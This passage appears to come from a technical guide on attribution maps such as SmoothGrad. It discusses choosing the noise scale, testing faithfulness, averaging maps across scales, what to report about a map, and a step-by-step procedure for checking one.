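A faithfulness test is valid only if the model's training included the kind of change the test makes. The training settings that Ye and Farnia describe include random crops but no added noise, so their maps at 15% noise depend on inputs that the networks were not trained to handle.

Guide Labs trains its model to fill in masked words, so an input with a masked word resembles the model's training inputs. But the training described in the paper masks each token independently, which rarely hides one whole sentence and leaves the rest of the text intact. It therefore prepares the model less well for explanations that hide sentences than for those that hide scattered words. For image networks, training on noisy copies of the images would help, but the new maps would explain the retrained network rather than the original.

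Another approach, ROAR, removes the top-ranked features from a whole dataset, trains a new model on what remains, and compares its accuracy with that of a model trained after random removal. The new model has been trained on data with these gaps, but again the result measures the new model rather than the one being explained. If neighbouring pixels repeat the removed evidence, the new model can learn from them, and a fine-scale map that correctly identified the pixels the original model used may score poorly.

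### Sweeping across scales

A sweep computes the map at a series of scales and records which features change rank and at what scale. In the two-feature model at x₂ = 0, the top-ranked feature would change at σ ≈ 0.083. Doubling σ at each step covers a wide range with few maps, and extra scales between steps can then locate a change more precisely.

Sampling error can look like an effect of scale, as it could with only 50 noisy copies in the two-feature model. Sarpong and Commey recommend measuring approximation error against a run with a larger budget before reporting that two methods disagree, and the same precaution applies when comparing two scales. A change in a feature's rank between scales is evidence of an effect of scale only if it is larger than the differences between repeated runs at one scale.

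A ranking that holds across the sweep can still be wrong. On the crest of the ripple, x₂ scores zero at every σ, so the maps would agree perfectly while all missing the same feature. Detecting this error requires changing the input and measuring how the prediction changes.

### One scale, an average or several maps

Reporting a single scale works well when the question fixes the size of the input change. For example, if a thermometer is accurate to half a degree, σ = 0.5 degrees is a natural choice for asking which reading's error could most affect a forecast. But a single map doesn't show whether the order of the features reverses at a nearby scale. In the two-feature model, a reader who sees only the map at σ = 0.1 would not know that the order was different at σ = 0.08.

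An average of the maps suits a case where changes of several sizes will occur and the user needs one ranking. To minimize infidelity over the mixture of sizes, the average should weight each map in proportion to the frequency of its size times σ². Equal weights are therefore usually wrong, even if all the sizes are equally common. Suppose half of the changes have a size of 0.05 and half a size of 0.2. The score of x₂ is 2.43 in the first map and 0.001 in the second, so the simple average is 1.21, which ranks x₂ above x₁. The weighted average gives x₂ a score of 0.14, which ranks x₁ first, and lowers the typical error from 0.21 to 0.13.

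Averaging scores across scales hides which scale each score came from. A feature with scores of 2 and −2 averages to zero, as does a feature that has no effect at either scale.

Showing maps at several scales suits an audit or the development of a model, where nobody yet knows which scale matters. This leaves out the least information, though a reversal can still fall between the chosen scales. Readers can also pick the map that supports the conclusion they prefer, but fixing the scales in advance and showing all of the maps makes this harder. The caption should say that each SmoothGrad map is the full gradient of a different smoothed model, so adding up maps from different noise levels has no meaning.

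Trying several scales and keeping the map that looks best is a poor way to choose a scale. People tend to prefer maps that outline the object, so if the network relies on the background, this method will favour a map that hides that reliance. Trying many scales also makes a lucky result more likely. If each map had an independent 10% chance of peaking on the object by luck, at least one of ten maps would do so about 65% of the time. The real figure is lower because maps at neighbouring scales resemble one another, but trying more scales still raises the chance.

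An automated score can have the same bias. Tan (2023), in *The Generalizability of Explanations*, trained a network to predict attribution maps from images of handwritten digits and gave higher scores to maps that were easier to predict. Smoothing with SmoothGrad improved the results considerably. Tan warns that an identical map for every image would be easy to learn without being reliable, and so also requires maps to differ more between different digits than between images of the same digit. But a map that copied the digit would probably do well on both measures, even though it would contain no information about the classifier.

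### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for studies that use attribution maps, and stress that it is a proposal and not an accepted standard. The scale enters several of the items. Here is how the list might look for a SmoothGrad map of the two-feature model at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model and output | x₁ + 0.2 sin(20x₂), raw output |
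| Features and display | Two single features, signed scores, no later smoothing |
| Baseline | None, because the scores are slopes |
| Altered inputs | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 in the units of the features |
| Path or sampling | Independent random draws for each feature |
| Mathematical guarantees | Linear in the model; scores need not add up to the output |
| Samples and uncertainty | 256 copies, standard error 0.17 for the score of x₂ |
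| Randomisation check | Not applicable, as the model has no trained weights |
| Faithfulness and stability | Typical error 0.13 where the output typically changes by 0.17; scores move by at most 0.04 if an input moves by 0.02 |
| Known failures | The features change places at σ ≈ 0.083 |

The checklist doesn't include a sweep or the smoothed model's own prediction. The sweep could go in the last row, and the prediction would fit in the row on altered inputs.

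### A procedure for checking a map

An analyst with access to the model can apply these checks in the following order:

1. Write down the prediction, the question and the size and kind of change that the question concerns, before looking at any maps.
2. Choose the scale that matches this change, along with half and double that scale.
3. At each scale, check whether the smoothed model or local fit still makes the prediction. If it doesn't, reject that scale as an explanation of the prediction.
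4. Compute each map at least twice with different random samples, and increase the number of samples until the important ranks stop changing.
5. Make new random changes of the stated kind and size, and compare their actual effects with the predicted ones. Divide the average squared error by the average squared change in the output. A value near 0 is good, and a value of 1 is no better than a map of zeros.
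6. Look at some of the altered inputs and compare them with the training data. If they are unlike anything in it, use smaller or more realistic changes.
7. Randomise the model's weights and confirm that the map changes. If retraining is affordable, test the method on planted evidence of several sizes.
8. Report the map for the chosen scale, the error from step 5, and every important change of rank at the neighbouring scales. If the error is large at every scale that fits the question, show the measured effects of the changes instead of a map.
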